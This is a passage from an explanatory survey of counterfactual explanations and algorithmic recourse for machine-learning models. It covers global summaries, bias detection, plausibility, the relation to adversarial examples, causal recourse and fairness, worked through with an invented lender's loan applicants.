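AReS has the lower cost on the last two datasets, but only for the few people it covers, who may have been the easiest to help. Some of the gap is due to the implementation. Ley and colleagues wrote a faster version of AReS that covered 99.8% of people in the payment data, but at an average cost of 4.2.

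A newer comparison, *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. AReS changed the decision for only 17% of people in US census data, while GLOBE-CE and a third method, GLANCE, had perfect or nearly perfect validity across the datasets presented. Furman and colleagues describe AReS as looking for a single fixed change for everybody. This is harder than finding 20 rules for subgroups, so the 17% may understate what AReS can do.

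Summaries lose some of the precision of individual explanations. "Raise your income" is correct for both of the lender's applicants, but neither can act on it without knowing how much more she needs to earn. A shared direction may also suit some members of the group poorly, such as an applicant who could more easily pay off a debt. Furman and colleagues found that moving a whole group together pushes people at its edges into combinations of values that are rare in the data. Individual counterfactuals had this problem to a lesser extent.

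### What this means for detecting bias

The law school results of Wachter and colleagues show why they preferred large-scale statistics for finding systematic bias. Only the two black students' counterfactuals changed race, so someone who read only the white students' explanations would have no reason to suspect that race affected any prediction. Even the black students' explanations don't show how often or how strongly race affects predictions for black students in general.

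Summaries can help people detect bias in a model. Rawal and Lakkaraju built a model that required people of one race to change twice as many features as others, and asked 21 participants whether it was biased. Of those who saw AReS rules, 90% detected a bias and 70% described it correctly, compared with 20% and none of those who saw averages of individual explanations. The test favoured AReS, because the biased model was itself a set of rules in the format that AReS produces. In a follow-up with 36 other people, 89% of those who saw AReS rules detected the bias in a neural network, compared with 44% of those who saw averages. For a logistic regression, both groups detected it equally often.

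A summary can also mislead. Ley and colleagues showed machine learning practitioners a model that set stricter conditions for women. Most of the rejected women already met the hardest of these conditions and needed only a small change, while most of the rejected men needed a larger one. Seven of the eight people who saw AReS rules reported a bias in the required changes, but none described it correctly, because the rules did not show how many people each applied to. GLOBE-CE showed these numbers, and seven of its eight users described the bias correctly. With a second model, which was biased against foreign workers, only four of the eight GLOBE-CE users answered correctly, and none of the AReS users did.

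Rawal and Lakkaraju themselves warn that AReS can hide a real bias, especially against groups with few members in the data, or show one that doesn't exist. They recommend running it several times with different settings, publishing each rule's accuracy, and treating any sign of bias as a reason to investigate.

Statistics about a model's decisions cannot fully replace such summaries, because two groups can have equal approval rates while the refused members of one group need much larger changes to be approved. In credit scoring, *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) found that making predictions fairer did not necessarily reduce differences in the changes people needed.

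## Realistic inputs and adversarial examples

A counterfactual can describe something that never occurs, even if it is valid and close to the original input. Dandl and Molnar give the example of a flat with ten rooms and 20 square metres of floor space. Ten-room flats and 20-square-metre flats both exist, so limiting each feature to its usual range would not rule out the combination.

A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles real inputs. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, add that it should resemble real cases in its new class. Suppose a model values a house at less than £500,000, but would value it at more if it had extra bedrooms in the same floor space. The altered house is still fairly similar to houses in general, because only one feature has changed, but it is unlike houses actually worth more than £500,000, which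 tend to be larger.

The invented lender's explanation could have the same flaw. Suppose nobody in the lender's records who has only two years in the job earns more than £40,000. The counterfactual with an income of £45,000 is still valid, but no past borrower resembles it. An income of £40,000 and four years in the job would also bring the score to 0. If that combination is common, it is the more plausible counterfactual, although its scaled Manhattan distance is larger (1.67 instead of 1.5).

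### The same search as an attack

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model misclassify it, usually a real input changed so slightly that people don't notice. The search for one can be identical to the search for a counterfactual. DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its class, which Wachter and colleagues called "a counterfactual by a different name".

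For a model with a linear score, f(x) = w·x + b, DeepFool changes the input by

δ = −(f(x) / ‖w‖²) w

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This moves the input in the direction that changes the score fastest, as far as the decision boundary. For the refused applicant, f(x) is −1.2 and ‖w‖² is 0.0564, so δ is about 21.3 × (0.08, −0.10, 0.20). That is £1,700 more income, £2,130 less debt and 4.3 more years in the job, exactly the counterfactual that unscaled Euclidean distance produced earlier.

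Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how close the two searches are in general. They used a version of Wachter and colleagues' loss in which λ multiplies the distance. For a linear score and a target score s, the best change simplifies to

δ = (s − f(x)) w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

With a target of 0, this approaches DeepFool's change as λ falls to 0. Pawelczyk and colleagues give a different value of λ for exact equality, but their formula misses the target at that value. They also found a similar match with a second attack, by Carlini and Wagner. For models that are only approximately linear around the input, they derived an upper limit on how much the results can differ, which shrinks as the input's score approaches the target.

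They then compared the methods on US census data and on COMPAS, the dataset about criminal defendants. For each person, they used a rank correlation to measure how closely two methods agreed on the order of the feature changes, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. On neural networks, the average correlation between Wachter and colleagues' method and the two attacks was between 0.92 and 0.97. It was 0.98 or higher between C-CHVAE, which searches with an autoencoder, and an attack that also uses a generative model. Between methods of different kinds, it was only 0.63 to 0.74.

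The set-up made agreement more likely because all the methods used Euclidean distance and could change every feature. Wachter and colleagues had named distance as one of the main differences between explanations and attacks, since attacks tend to make small changes to many features while a useful explanation changes few. For the refused applicant, the search with scaled Manhattan distance changes only income, raising it by £15,000, which is very different from DeepFool's result. The experiment therefore shows that the two searches can coincide, but not that a lender's explanations would normally resemble attacks.

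### What makes an example adversarial

Wachter and colleagues saw realism as a second difference between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, because adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider the two formally equivalent and argue that the difference is in what the inputs mean to people. An explanation can state a change in income in words, but not a change in hundreds of pixel values.

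Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that researchers have built attacks for tables of meaningful features and sensible counterfactuals for images. He proposes a different criterion, that only adversarial examples must be misclassified. He imagines a classifier of handwritten digits that is always right. For an image of a 3, a similar-looking 9 would be a good counterfactual. But this classifier has no adversarial examples, so the two concepts cannot be the same.

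He adds a smaller difference in distance. A counterfactual c has to be as close as possible to the input x, while an adversarial example a only has to be within some tolerance ε:

- Counterfactual: d(x, c) is as small as possible, subject to f(c) ≠ f(x).
- Adversarial example: d(x, a) < ε, f(a) ≠ f(x), and f(a) differs from the true label of a.

The criterion also helps explain why the same search tends to produce attacks on image classifiers but explanations for tabular data. The training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images of different classes are usually far apart. The nearest input that the model classifies differently is therefore likely to be unlike its training data, which makes the classification unreliable. Tabular data has fewer features with simpler relationships, so models extrapolate better. Distance measures that favour changing few features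 also preserve more of those relationships.

Freiesleben uses a loan application to contrast counterfactual explanations with adversarial examples. The bank's form asks about salary, open loans and pets. An explanation might be that the applicant would have got the loan with €5,000 more salary and one fewer open loan. To trick the system, she could instead claim two more pets than she has. In his later thesis, Freiesleben describes adversarial examples as counterfactual explanations that change the prediction but not the thing the model is supposed to predict.

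### A borderline applicant

Suppose a third applicant to the invented lender has an income of £44,000, a debt of £8,000 and two years in the job. Her score is −0.08, and an extra £1,000 of income would get her approved. To tell whether the altered application is adversarial, the lender would need to know whether a person with the altered values would repay. It has never lent to her, and experts could reasonably disagree about such a marginal case.

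Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have no true label, and by his definition these cannot be adversarial. The altered application therefore counts only as a counterfactual, even though there is no evidence that approving it would be right.

Measuring the counterfactual's similarity to an attack does not settle the matter either, because the two are close for anyone near the decision boundary, whether or not the model is right about that person. DeepFool would give this applicant £113 more income, £142 less debt and about three more months in the job. Each change is a fifteenth of the first applicant's. The counterfactual's change is also a fifteenth as large, at £1,000 compared with £15,000, so the gap between the counterfactual and the attack shrinks by the same factor.

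A more promising test comes from Freiesleben's suggestion that adversarial examples are small changes to causally irrelevant features that unjustly influence the prediction. This test needs no true label. Pets don't affect repayment, so the pet trick is adversarial even for a borderline applicant, while a real pay rise presumably does help her repay. An invented pay rise doesn't help her repay, but it produces the same application form as a real one, so the lender would have to check her payslip as well as the model. Freiesleben acknowledges that full causal models are extremely difficult to obtain, but he thinks partial knowledge will often be enough.

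### Keeping counterfactuals close to real data

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, were concerned about advice such as telling a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double her salary. Their method treats past cases as points on a map and connects those that are close together. Each connection has a length that depends on its distance and on how common such cases are:

length = −log(density at the midpoint) × distance

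A step through a region with a density of 0.01 counts as more than six times as long as an equal step through a region with a density of 0.5. The method then finds the shortest route to a past case that has the desired decision, a sufficiently confident prediction and enough similar cases around it. The developer can remove connections that represent impossible changes, and a user can remove those that represent changes they are unwilling to make, such as getting divorced.

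The intermediate steps towards a counterfactual also matter. In their method, FACE, Poyiadzi and colleagues prefer a distant case that the applicant can reach through a series of common cases to a closer one separated from the applicant by a region without data. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) builds on FACE and also favours paths through likely cases, but uses a Bayesian network, which models how the features depend on one another.

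Van Looveren and Klaise use prototypes instead. They run the input and the training cases through the encoder half of an autoencoder. The prototype of a class is the average of the encoded cases in that class that are nearest to the input. The search then minimises the usual loss plus a penalty for distance from the nearest prototype of another class:

θ × ‖encoding of the counterfactual − prototype‖²

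The prototype also saves queries. With black-box access to a classifier of 28 × 28-pixel images, estimating the slope of the prediction takes 1,568 queries per step, two for each pixel. Because the prototype already draws the search towards another class, the developer can drop the prediction from the loss and make one query per step to check whether the class has changed.

Searching with a generative model, as C-CHVAE does, also favours realistic inputs, but those inputs can still be adversarial examples. The attack that agreed closely with C-CHVAE in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments also searches with a generative model, to make its adversarial examples look natural.

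Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, require a counterfactual to be connected to the training data. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path links it to a correctly classified training case of the same class without crossing a decision boundary. A counterfactual is unjustified if it lies in an isolated pocket that the model assigns to the desired class but that contains no correctly classified training case of that class.

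To look for such pockets, they sampled many points around each test case, as far out as the nearest correctly classified training case of another class. They checked which points with the new class they could link to a training case in small steps. Depending on the dataset and model, between 29% and 81% of test cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The 81% was for a random forest trained on reoffending data, where on average 27% of nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

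Search methods end up in these pockets less often than one might expect from the 81%. Laugel and colleagues tested three methods on cases where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the reoffending data, 94% to 98% of the results were justified, but the figure fell to 63% for two methods on a small dataset of iris flowers.

Justification is also a weaker condition than plausibility. Logistic regression, which has a straight decision boundary like the invented lender's, cannot produce unjustified counterfactuals. All the lender's approved applications form one connected region, so the £45,000 counterfactual is justified even if nobody with two years in the job has ever earned that much.

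### What plausibility costs

More plausible counterfactuals usually lie further from the original input. Dandl and Molnar show this for a 58-year-old woman with an unskilled job who wants to borrow 6,143 over 48 months to buy a car. The model puts her chance of being a good credit risk at 24.2%, and the search looks for changes that raise it above 50%. It minimises distance, the number of changed features and the gap to the nearest real case at the same time, so it returns a range of compromises, including these:

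| Changes | Distance from her | Gap to nearest real case |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled job, loan 20 months shorter | 0.108 | 0.036 |
| Skilled job, loan 24 months shorter, 6 years younger | 0.126 | 0.018 |
| Male, loan 24 months shorter, 3 years younger | 0.195 | 0.012 |
| Male, loan 24 months shorter, 4 years younger, amount 1,254 smaller | 0.204 | 0.002 |

The last counterfactual almost matches a real customer, but it is nearly twice as far from her as the first and changes four features instead of two. It would also require her to become younger and male. Plausibility means that someone like the counterfactual exists, but it does not ensure that she could become that person.

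Restricting the search can also hide flaws from anyone who wants to inspect the model. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a random forest that, because of a few chance splits, approves incomes between £33,000 and £33,200 but refuses those just above and below. Advising an applicant to earn £33,100 would be foolish, but an auditor would want to know about this range because anyone who discovered it could exploit it by misstating their income. A search restricted to well-populated regions might never find it.

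Laugel and colleagues conclude that no existing method is faithful enough to both the classifier and the real data. Freiesleben considers misclassified counterfactuals useful for finding bugs and contesting decisions. An auditor therefore has good reason to search for counterfactuals without plausibility conditions, even if the lender applies such conditions to the counterfactuals in its letters to applicants.

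### Images

Changing one pixel of an image rarely means anything to a person, so neither the number of changed pixels nor the size of the changes is a good measure of distance. In an example from Van Looveren and Klaise, a search that penalised unrealistic images in general changed a few pixels of a handwritten 5. The classifier then labelled it a 3, although it still looked like a 5. With the prototype penalty, the search changed more pixels and produced a recognisable 6. FACE uses only real images. Starting from a 0, it found a series of them that led through differently shaped zeros to an 8.

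One might instead measure distance in the later layers of a neural network, which often respond to objects and shapes. Freiesleben considers this promising but doubts it would be enough. Some features in these layers respond to several unrelated things. Adversarial images also look almost identical to the originals, so any sensible measure should treat them as close, and the search would still find them. He concludes that the problem lies partly in the classifiers, which have not learned the concepts people use to tell objects apart.

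### Text

With text, a language model can make the edit. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five methods on a classifier based on BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. The classifier judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive and, in a separate task, whether a sentence contained the answer to a question. The comparison used 1,000 examples of each task.

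HotFlip, originally an attack, uses the classifier's gradients to choose the word substitutions with the greatest effect. CLOSS does much the same, but a language model first proposes words that fit the sentence. Polyjuice is a small language model trained on pairs of original and altered sentences. Both versions of FIZLE prompt GPT-4 Turbo, but one first asks it which words matter.

McAleese and Keane measured how often the edit changed the classifier's output, how similar the edited text was to the original (1 means identical), and the edited text's perplexity. Perplexity is lower when another language model, GPT-2, predicts the text better.

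| Method | Reviews: validity | Similarity | Perplexity | Questions: validity | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, direct | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

CLOSS changed the classifier's output most reliably, while the language models wrote more natural text. GPT-4 Turbo did well on film reviews without access to the classifier's gradients, but usually failed on the questions. Asking it to first identify the important words lowered validity on both tasks.

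None of the three measures shows whether the edited text really belongs to the new class. Changing "I liked the movie" to "I hated the movie" reverses the meaning as well as the output. A substitution that leaves the review positive but makes BERT classify it as negative would count as equally valid, although it is adversarial by Freiesleben's criterion. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's failures may also be cases in which it changed the meaning correctly but BERT's classification stayed the same. Someone would have to read and label the edited sentences to separate these cases.

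## From changed features to actions a person can take

A counterfactual can be valid and plausible but still useless as advice. The refused loan applicant knows that an income of £45,000 would have changed the lender's decision. Before relying on that figure, she needs to know whether she can raise her income that far and whether doing so would change anything else on her application. A change is actionable if the person could make it. Recourse is a person's ability to obtain a better decision from a model through actions they can take.

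A change can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the lender's formula gave points for age, being ten years older might get the applicant approved, but she can't make herself older. She could take a better-paid job, but her years in the job would go back to zero and the lender might refuse her again.

### Features a person cannot change

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) sorts features by whether and how a person can change them. Immutable features, such as age, are outside a person's control. The paper also rules out changes to marital status, although people do marry and divorce. Conditionally immutable features can change in only one direction, such as having a doctorate, which a person can gain but not give up. The remaining features are actionable within limits. For example, a person can go from five credit cards to three, but the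 number must be whole.

To find the cheapest change for one person, they list the permitted changes to each actionable feature and give each a cost. An integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, then selects at most one change per feature. With x as the input, a as the change and A(x) as the set of permitted changes, it solves

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

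A linear model approves an applicant when the points gained add up to at least the missing score, which is 1.2 for the refused applicant. In the experiments, a standard solver took less than a tenth of a second per person.

If no permitted combination of changes is enough, the solver proves it. Most search methods can't do this, because failing to find a counterfactual doesn't show that none exists. Suppose the applicant wants to reapply in a year. By then she could earn at most £2,000 more, pay off her whole debt and have one more year in the job. These changes would add 0.16, 0.80 and 0.20 to her score, a total of 1.16. This isn't enough, so she has no recourse within a year.

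If she could earn £3,000 more, the total would be 1.24 and she would have recourse. The proof therefore depends on the limits the developer sets. Ustun and colleagues recommend generous limits, so that auditors don't wrongly conclude that people have no recourse. A model then counts as offering recourse even if somebody's income would have to rise from $50,000 to $1 million, but the size of the required change makes such cases easy to spot. The proof also covers only linear models and rules that a developer can rewrite in linear form. For other models, a linear approximation near the person's input may find a change that works, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

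A linear model gives everyone recourse if it uses only actionable features and doesn't refuse everybody. If it uses even one immutable feature, some people may have no recourse. High accuracy doesn't guarantee recourse either. Ustun and colleagues construct a case in which the most accurate classifier possible leaves anyone who lacks a particular immutable feature without recourse.

They then audited credit models by running the programme for each refused person. They defined cost as the largest change in any one feature, measured in percentiles of the population. A cost of 0.25 means that the person would have to move at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more to be approved.

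In data on 30,000 credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues trained nine versions of a model with increasingly strong penalties on its weights, a routine way to make a model use fewer features. The error rate barely changed, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and under the stronger penalties some people had no recourse at all. The cause was a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. They point out that a developer could replace it with a feature for recent defaults, which can change as time passes.

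A second audit examined young adults, who are scarce in lenders' data because they often lack the credit history to get loans. One model was trained on data from people of all ages and another only on data from people aged 35 and over. Each model approved 10% of people. Among young adults, the median cost of the changes needed for approval was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. An applicant could not have discovered this difference from her own explanation.

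### One action, several features

Barocas and colleagues object that features do not map neatly to actions. Someone who needs a higher income can ask for a raise, work longer hours or find a new job, and each of these may affect the rest of the application differently. For the refused applicant, some of the possibilities are:

| What happens | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
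| Income rises and nothing else changes | 45 | 8 | 2 | 0 | Approve |
| She takes a new job at £45,000 | 45 | 8 | 0 | −0.4 | Deny |
| She takes a new job at £50,000 | 50 | 8 | 0 | 0 | Approve |
| She stays two years and reaches £40,000 | 40 | 8 | 4 | 0 | Approve |

If she follows the explanation by moving to a job that pays £45,000, the lender refuses her again. She qualifies with an income £5,000 lower than the explanation stated if she stays in her current job. The explanation mentioned only income, so she had no reason to think that leaving her job would count against her.

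Ustun and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own lists of changes. They suggest naming the features that must stay the same, or recommending a larger change as a buffer. A figure of £50,000 would protect this applicant if she changed jobs, but would be higher than she needed if she stayed.

The most useful feature to mention also depends on how long each change would take. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who could get credit with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the job. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, he might as well stay in the job until he qualifies. If he needs the money now and can move to a better-paid job straight away, income is the more useful feature to mention.

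Following advice about credit can also affect other parts of a person's life. Someone who plans to change jobs for better health insurance would have to give up that plan to build up years with their current employer. A higher income, by contrast, has benefits well beyond the loan, so it may be worth more effort than its distance in the data suggests.

The lender knows none of this. To give the applicant suitable advice, it would need to find out about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because a lender that wanted to respect her choices would have to intrude on her privacy. She might volunteer the information, as people do with a lawyer, but a lender, unlike a lawyer, has no duty to act in her interest.

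### The cheapest intervention

Pearl's structural causal models offer a way to calculate the side effects of an action. Such a model combines a set of functions F, one for each observed variable, with a probability distribution over background variables U, which are determined by factors outside the model (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, 2026). A causal graph omits the functions and uses arrows to show only which variables directly affect which others.

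Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use such a model to look for the cheapest intervention instead of the nearest approved input. Let A be a set of actions, each of which fixes a variable at a new value, and h the classifier. They solve

minimise cost(A; x), subject to h(x*) ≠ h(x) and x* = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

F⁻¹(x) recovers the person's background values from the application. F_A then recalculates every variable with the actions in place. Further conditions can exclude actions the person couldn't take and unrealistic results.

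In one of their examples, an applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves if salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000, and this applicant is at $200,000. A salary of $100,000 would be enough by itself, as would a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary:

balance = 0.3 × salary + U

The applicant's background value is 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500. With a salary of $85,000, the balance becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000, and the total is 85,000 + 140,000 = $225,000. So a $10,000 raise is enough, although the ordinary counterfactual required $25,000.

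Karimi and colleagues measure the effort a change takes by dividing its size by the feature's range. By this measure, putting an extra $5,000 in the bank takes about twice as much effort as earning $10,000 more. They count only the changes a person makes deliberately, so the $3,000 of additional savings adds no effort. That is reasonable for someone who saves out of habit, but less so for someone who finds saving hard.

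They also tested the approach on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, the ordinary method recommended waiting six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which reduced the estimated effort by 42%. In the causal model, the smaller loan also shortened the repayment period to 22 months. Karimi and colleagues call features like the repayment period, which the man could change only indirectly, mutable but non-actionable. They give credit scores as another example.

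Across 50 refused people, the ordinary recommendations required on average 39% more effort than the causal ones for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree. Karimi and colleagues estimated the equations from data but assumed the causal graph, so these differences hold only if that graph is correct.

Side effects can also increase the change a person needs to make. In an example from Plečko and colleagues, a lender approves a loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1. Someone with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 seems to need 0.5 more income. But if spending rises by α for each extra unit of income, they need 0.5 / (1 − α) more. This doubles the increase to 1 for people who spend half of any extra income, and no increase is enough for people who spend all of it.

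### When nobody knows the causal graph

Lenders rarely know how their applicants' features affect one another. Suppose the invented lender's records show that people who earn £1,000 more owe £250 less on average. Two explanations could fit these records equally well. People may use extra income to pay off debts, in which case each extra £1,000 would add 0.105 to the applicant's score instead of 0.08, and a raise of about £11,430 would be enough. Or debt may hold incomes back, because people with debts can't afford to retrain. In that case her debt would stay at £8,000 after the same raise, her score would be −0.29 and the lender would refuse her.

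Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, look for one action that works under every candidate graph. In their example, the data can't show whether a mortgage applicant's savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other, but changing both savings and debt works under both and takes only slightly more effort. For the invented lender's applicant, a £15,000 raise also works under every candidate graph.

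Sometimes no such action exists, so a second version of their method requires success under only a given share of the graphs. Li and colleagues compared the two versions on simulated data with 20 variables and 20 candidate graphs:

| Requirement | People offered an action, out of 1,000 | Actions that really worked |
|---|---|---|
| Works under all 20 graphs | 341 | 251 |
| Works under at least 16 | 436 | 184 |

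More people received advice under the looser requirement, but the advice helped fewer of them. All 436 actions also passed a second check on fresh samples from the fitted models, so a lender would have had no warning that most would fail.

In a simulated loan problem with eight candidate graphs, it helped to loosen the requirement that an action work under every graph. When applicants could not increase their savings directly, only 19 out of 1,000 had an action that worked under all eight. When an action had to work under at least four, 202 people received one, and the number of actual successes also rose. Li and colleagues could count successes only because they had generated the data themselves. With real applicants, the true graph might not be among the candidates, for instance if an unmeasured factor affected both income and debt.

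Even the correct graph may not determine what a change would do for one person. Plečko and colleagues describe two models in which a feature X, either 0 or 1, affects a quantity W, and the system approves if W is at least 1. In one model, W is X plus random noise. In the other, the noise changes sign when X is 1. Positive and negative noise are equally common, so both models produce the same data. For a person with X = 0 and W = −0.5, changing X to 1 would raise W to 0.5 in the first model, and the system would still refuse them. In the second model, the same change would raise W to 1.5, and the system would approve them.

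Karimi and colleagues' method also assumes that a person's background values stay the same. Plečko and colleagues imagine a student who fails an exam, attends the teaching assistants' office hours and retakes it two weeks later. Her ability carries over to the second attempt, but her sleep and stress may change. They therefore treat the background values at the two attempts as related but not identical.

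We also don't know how closely they are related. Plečko and colleagues either assume a particular statistical relationship or estimate it from data on the same people before and after they acted. If such data contradict the assumed relationship, the researchers estimate the effects of actions directly. A lender could collect these data from people who reapply, though they may differ from people who give up.

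### Getting approved and becoming able to repay

An action can change a model's prediction without changing what the model is supposed to predict. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, imagine a hospital that admits untested visitors only if a model predicts that they are unlikely to have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may hide a symptom and get in, but this doesn't change whether they are infected. The paper calls this gaming, meaning acceptance without improvement. Getting vaccinated would instead lower the visitor's risk of infection.

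Causal recourse in the style of Karimi and colleagues doesn't prevent gaming, because its goal is still a different prediction. König and colleagues replace that goal with a condition on the real outcome:

P(Y = 1 after the action | x, action) ≥ γ

Y is the outcome, such as repaying a loan, and γ is a chosen level of confidence. The search then recommends changes only to features that cause the outcome. Suppose time in the job is only a sign of steady character and does not affect repayment. If the applicant stayed six more years just to qualify, the lender would approve her, but she would be no more likely to repay. An improvement-focused method would recommend only more income or less debt.

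König and colleagues compared the approaches on simulated data, where they knew the causes. In one task, a model predicted programming skill from people's degrees, experience and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as submitting more code. Almost nobody who followed this advice became more skilled. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience, which did help.

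Improving is little use to an applicant if the model still rejects them. König and colleagues show that, for a suitable predictor with decision threshold t, an action that brings the desired outcome with probability γ leads to acceptance with probability at least (γ − t) / (1 − t). If γ is 0.95 and t is 0.5, the person has at least a 90% chance of acceptance.

They argue that improvement is in both sides' interest. An employer that promises to honour advice about GitHub activity commits itself to hiring unqualified people. If it makes no such promise, applicants may do the work for nothing. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, add that such advice can stop working if many people follow it and the company retrains its model.

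The argument is less convincing to an applicant who wants a decision soon, since earning a degree takes far more effort than making a GitHub profile look busier. König and colleagues accept that improvement usually takes more effort than gaming, and that gaming may be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose. Their method also requires knowledge of what causes the outcome, not just how the features affect one another.

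Advice that ignores the outcome can be perverse. Ustun and colleagues generated a list of changes for a 28-year-old that includes being 60 to 89 days late with a payment once instead of never. The model had presumably picked up an accidental pattern, and the programme that generated the list did not exclude changes that make a borrower a worse credit risk.

### The same change at different costs

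Qualifying for a loan can be harder for one person than for another with an identical application. Suppose a man and a woman both have an income of £30,000, a debt of £8,000 and two years in the job, and both stay with their employers. His pay rises by £2,000 a year and hers by £1,000. He qualifies for the loan after four years and she after five, although they received the same explanation. A distance calculated from their applications would be the same for both.

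Ustun and colleagues trained a model on German credit data without using gender. They found that recourse could still require different amounts of effort for men and women with the same actual outcome and similar predicted risk.

*Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) proposes standards for individuals and for groups. Similar individuals should receive similar counterfactuals, and protected groups should have equally effective options and a similar number to choose from. In one example, two applicants with comparable finances are refused. One learns that a salary increase of 10,000 would be enough, while the other learns that she needs a co-signer and a better credit score. The paper treats this difference as a sign of bias.

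Giving two applicants different advice may be unfair, but the arguments of Barocas and colleagues suggest caution. If one applicant can easily get a raise and the other has a relative willing to co-sign, different advice serves both of them better. Identical advice can also be unfair, for example if a woman has to wait an extra year because of it. Judging whether recourse is fair therefore requires knowing how hard the suggested changes are for each person. Lenders mostly don't have this information and could get it only by asking for more personal details.

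### Advice or understanding

Advice about what to change may not reveal why the model decided as it did. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, describe a bank that refuses a 65-year-old man a loan. Being five to ten years younger would have got him the loan, and so would owing $50,000 less and earning $20,000 a year more. He can act only on the second explanation, but the first shows him that his age counted most in the decision and might give him grounds for a complaint.

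Some philosophers would give priority to explanations a person can act on. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh cite Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, who argue that people need to know which actions reliably lead to which decisions in order to plan their lives. Ustun and colleagues argue that people without recourse have no influence over decisions that affect their livelihood, and that models used in lending and hiring should provide recourse.

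Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reply that such advice can shift responsibility from the institution to the applicant. They compare it to a landlord's explanation of a fire that spread through a block of flats because the developer used illegal flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept the walls clear of furniture and installed fountains along them. The tenants could do this in their next flat, but the explanation hides the developer's fault. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that advice about recourse rests on the assumption that the system is fair, so explanations should aim at understanding first.

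This objection is strong against a letter that mentions only debt and income, but weaker against recourse as a standard for models. The audits by Ustun and colleagues did not assume the models were fair, and they showed how badly a model trained without data on young people treated young applicants. The two aims also conflict only if the bank sends a single explanation. It could tell the 65-year-old both that his age counted most against him and that he would qualify with less debt and more income.

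### Counterfactuals about race

People can't change their race to get a different decision, but they might use an explanation that involves a different race to contest the decision they got. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart question whether such explanations make sense. They discuss the sentence "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan." We have to decide what race is before we can judge whether that sentence is true.

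Kasirzadeh and Smart consider three views of race. If race were a biological category, one could imagine changing Nora's race and nothing else about her, but they regard this view as scientifically outdated. Racial sceptics hold that races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. Social constructivists hold that history, political power and social hierarchy created racial categories. On that view, Kasirzadeh and Smart argue, one cannot change a person's race separately from everything else about them. They conclude that counterfactuals about race can depend on an incoherent theory of race. Anyone who uses such counterfactuals should at least state which conception of race they adopted, whom they consulted about it and what they hold fixed.

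Kusner and colleagues, who defined counterfactual fairness, argue instead that researchers can experiment on particular aspects of race, such as how others perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that there is no universally agreed perception of race. That is true, but some experiments don't need one. A researcher can send employers identical applications under different names and count the interview invitations each name receives. This measures how employers respond to the names, and the result doesn't depend on what race is.

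Changing the race recorded in a model's input is even more straightforward. When Wachter and colleagues' search changed the recorded race of two students from black to white, it showed something about how their network used that feature. The objection threatens claims of a different kind, such as what grades those students would have had if they had been white, which the search did not establish.

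The objection also applies to the earlier claim that the invented lender's applicant would have got the loan if she had belonged to another racial group. That claim assumes that local employers would have kept her on, and that her income, debt and the rest of her life would have been the same.

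## Choosing among several valid explanations

The invented lender's refused applicant has at least four valid counterfactuals, each of which supplies the missing 1.2 points:

| Change | Points gained | Scaled Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| Earn £15,000 more | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Stay in the job six more years | 1.2 | 2 |
| Clear the debt and earn £5,000 more | 0.8 + 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Clear the debt and stay two more years | 0.8 + 0.4 | 2.7 |

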